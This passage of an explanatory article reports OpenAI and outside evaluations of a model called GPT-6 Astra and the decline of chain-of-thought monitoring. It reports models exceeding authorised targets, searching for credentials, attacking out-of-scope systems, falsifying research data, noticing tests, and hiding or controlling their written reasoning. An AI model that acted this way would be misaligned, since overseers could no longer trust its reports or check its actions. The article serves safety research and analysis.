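Astra did better than Sol on most alignment tests, in some cases by a wide margin. The first row below comes from OpenAI's launch announcement and describes a test the company built after the Hugging Face incident. The next three come from an OpenAI simulation in which each model continued 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's employees, using simulated tools. Serious flags mark behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The last row comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

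| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Minor flags in the same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a test in the same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

Flags for searching for credentials, however, became more common. In simulated security challenges run by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts when nobody had told it whether the internet was off limits. With an explicit prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't say how much this affected its behavior.

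In the system card, OpenAI argues that it can accept weaker monitoring for now because Astra is less likely to misbehave, but some of the evidence for better behaviour depends on monitoring. To test whether Astra behaved well only because it noticed the simulation, OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced that suspicion, and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This check can only account for suspicions the model writes down, and Astra writes down less. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. It said that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions, after only three days of testing, were not substantial evidence either way. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

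The behavioural results are still some evidence, because suspicion alone can't easily explain a large drop in serious flags across 54,000 realistic tasks. When the judge compared simulated continuations with real ones, it picked Astra's as real 42.6% of the time, not far below chance.

OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. It promised to share more about its approach in the following months.

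### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI could remove the loop if it caused the decline, but if the decline comes from models getting better, there is much less anyone can do short of slowing AI development.

Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper and then a researcher at OpenAI, took the second view. He said the company believed the drop came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes in architecture or from training that directly graded the reasoning. Redwood Research said the public evidence was consistent with depth contributing to the drop.

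The system card supports Korbak only in part. OpenAI doesn't name recurrence in its discussion of causes, and writes that it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are not "differentially due to any architectural changes". That statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought, where one would expect a loop to help because it gives the model more computation before each token. OpenAI attributes most of the monitoring gap to Astra writing less. It also reports that the two changes are correlated, which makes it even harder to say that architecture affected neither.

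The two explanations also overlap. Developers adopt loops because loops make a model more capable at a given size, so some of the "jump in intelligence" could be the effect of the loop. Only OpenAI could separate the two for Astra, by training one version with the loop and one without to the same general ability, then comparing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave several reasons, none of them architectural, why OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He wrote that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. This blurs the boundary between reasoning and messages, which OpenAI had tried to keep since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI hid that model's chain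 of thought from users partly to avoid having to train it to look presentable. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November, OpenAI published a study of what affects monitorability at each stage of a model's development, with Pachocki and Korbak among its authors. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, using two proxies, no-CoT capability and controllability, both of which had risen sharply in Astra. No-CoT capability bears on whether a model needs to write its reasoning down, and controllability bears on whether the model will keep that reasoning candid if it has some reason to change it.

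| Stage | Effect OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average next-token prediction loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity goes with more silent reasoning, as we would expect. When a training text contains "17 × 24 = 408", the model can predict "408" well only if it can work out the product in the single pass after the equals sign. Much human writing also gives conclusions without showing every step, and a model that predicts those conclusions well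 has learned to do some of the steps without writing them out.

This is the most uncomfortable result in the study because a company can't easily stop improving perplexity, which is close to the whole purpose of pretraining, whereas it can choose not to build loops or train on the chain of thought.

The finding on architecture is in some tension with what OpenAI had said in September. It is consistent with the system card, whose denial covered only controllability, but harder to reconcile with Korbak's broader claim about monitorability, although "some architectural changes" need not include whatever OpenAI did in Astra.

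Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas in earlier models more of this training had gone with less controllability. The rise came even though OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and in September the company said it was still looking for the cause. Model-generated data is a plausible part of the cause, because text written by earlier models may include reasoning already shaped to fit an instruction, and a new model would learn from it.

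Both proxies are imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can disguise its reasoning when asked may never do so unasked. Even so, the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This forecast is more credible because they had commercial reasons to find otherwise.

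### After Astra

The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected when it warned about this in May.

In a forum post of 5 December about the loop, draganover argues that every leading developer should publish how perplexity and silent reasoning are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. The figures that follow come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, so they need checking against the original.

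According to Barlark, OpenAI included Astra among the models it used to fit its trend line between perplexity and silent reasoning, which made Astra look typical. When the line was fitted only to earlier models, Astra landed about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, landed about 8 above on another. If that is right, something besides perplexity raised both models' silent reasoning ability. The loop is an obvious candidate, and this is the best public evidence for Redwood's position. But it isn't proof, because Astra's training data and reinforcement learning also changed, and a few familiar problems in that data could raise a score too.

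According to an estimate in the same digest, an unreleased OpenAI model with no visible reasoning could do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). Greenblatt's trend from a year earlier would put the figure at about 9 minutes by now. The tests may not be comparable, but even the bottom of the range is well above the trend.

### Was it ever going to last?

People who had promoted chain-of-thought monitoring had warned that this could happen. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) called monitoring a "fragile" opportunity in its subtitle. It described safety researchers as lucky that models reason in natural language, and listed four ways that luck could end: drift away from legible English, training pressure on the reasoning, indirect effects of other training, and a move to latent reasoning, which it called "probably most worrying".

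Ordinary progress in pretraining was not on the list, but it now looks like one of the main causes. That strengthens the case that written reasoning was always too fragile to rely on for long. It was informative because models were bad at thinking without it, and developers were always going to fix that. On this view, the argument over Astra's loop is about whether written reasoning stops being informative a year or two sooner, and effort would be better spent on whatever replaces the chain of thought.

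That seems too fatalistic. A year or two matters a good deal if researchers need the time to build a replacement, which doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's results as a reason to develop ways of auditing alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Pachocki hopes to combine such reading with monitors that directly access a network's internal states, and Barlark reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also points to such monitors. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

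Developers may also be able to recover some of the model's written reasoning by rewarding informative reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues did. Such training doesn't make the model need the text, so a later round of training could undo the gain.
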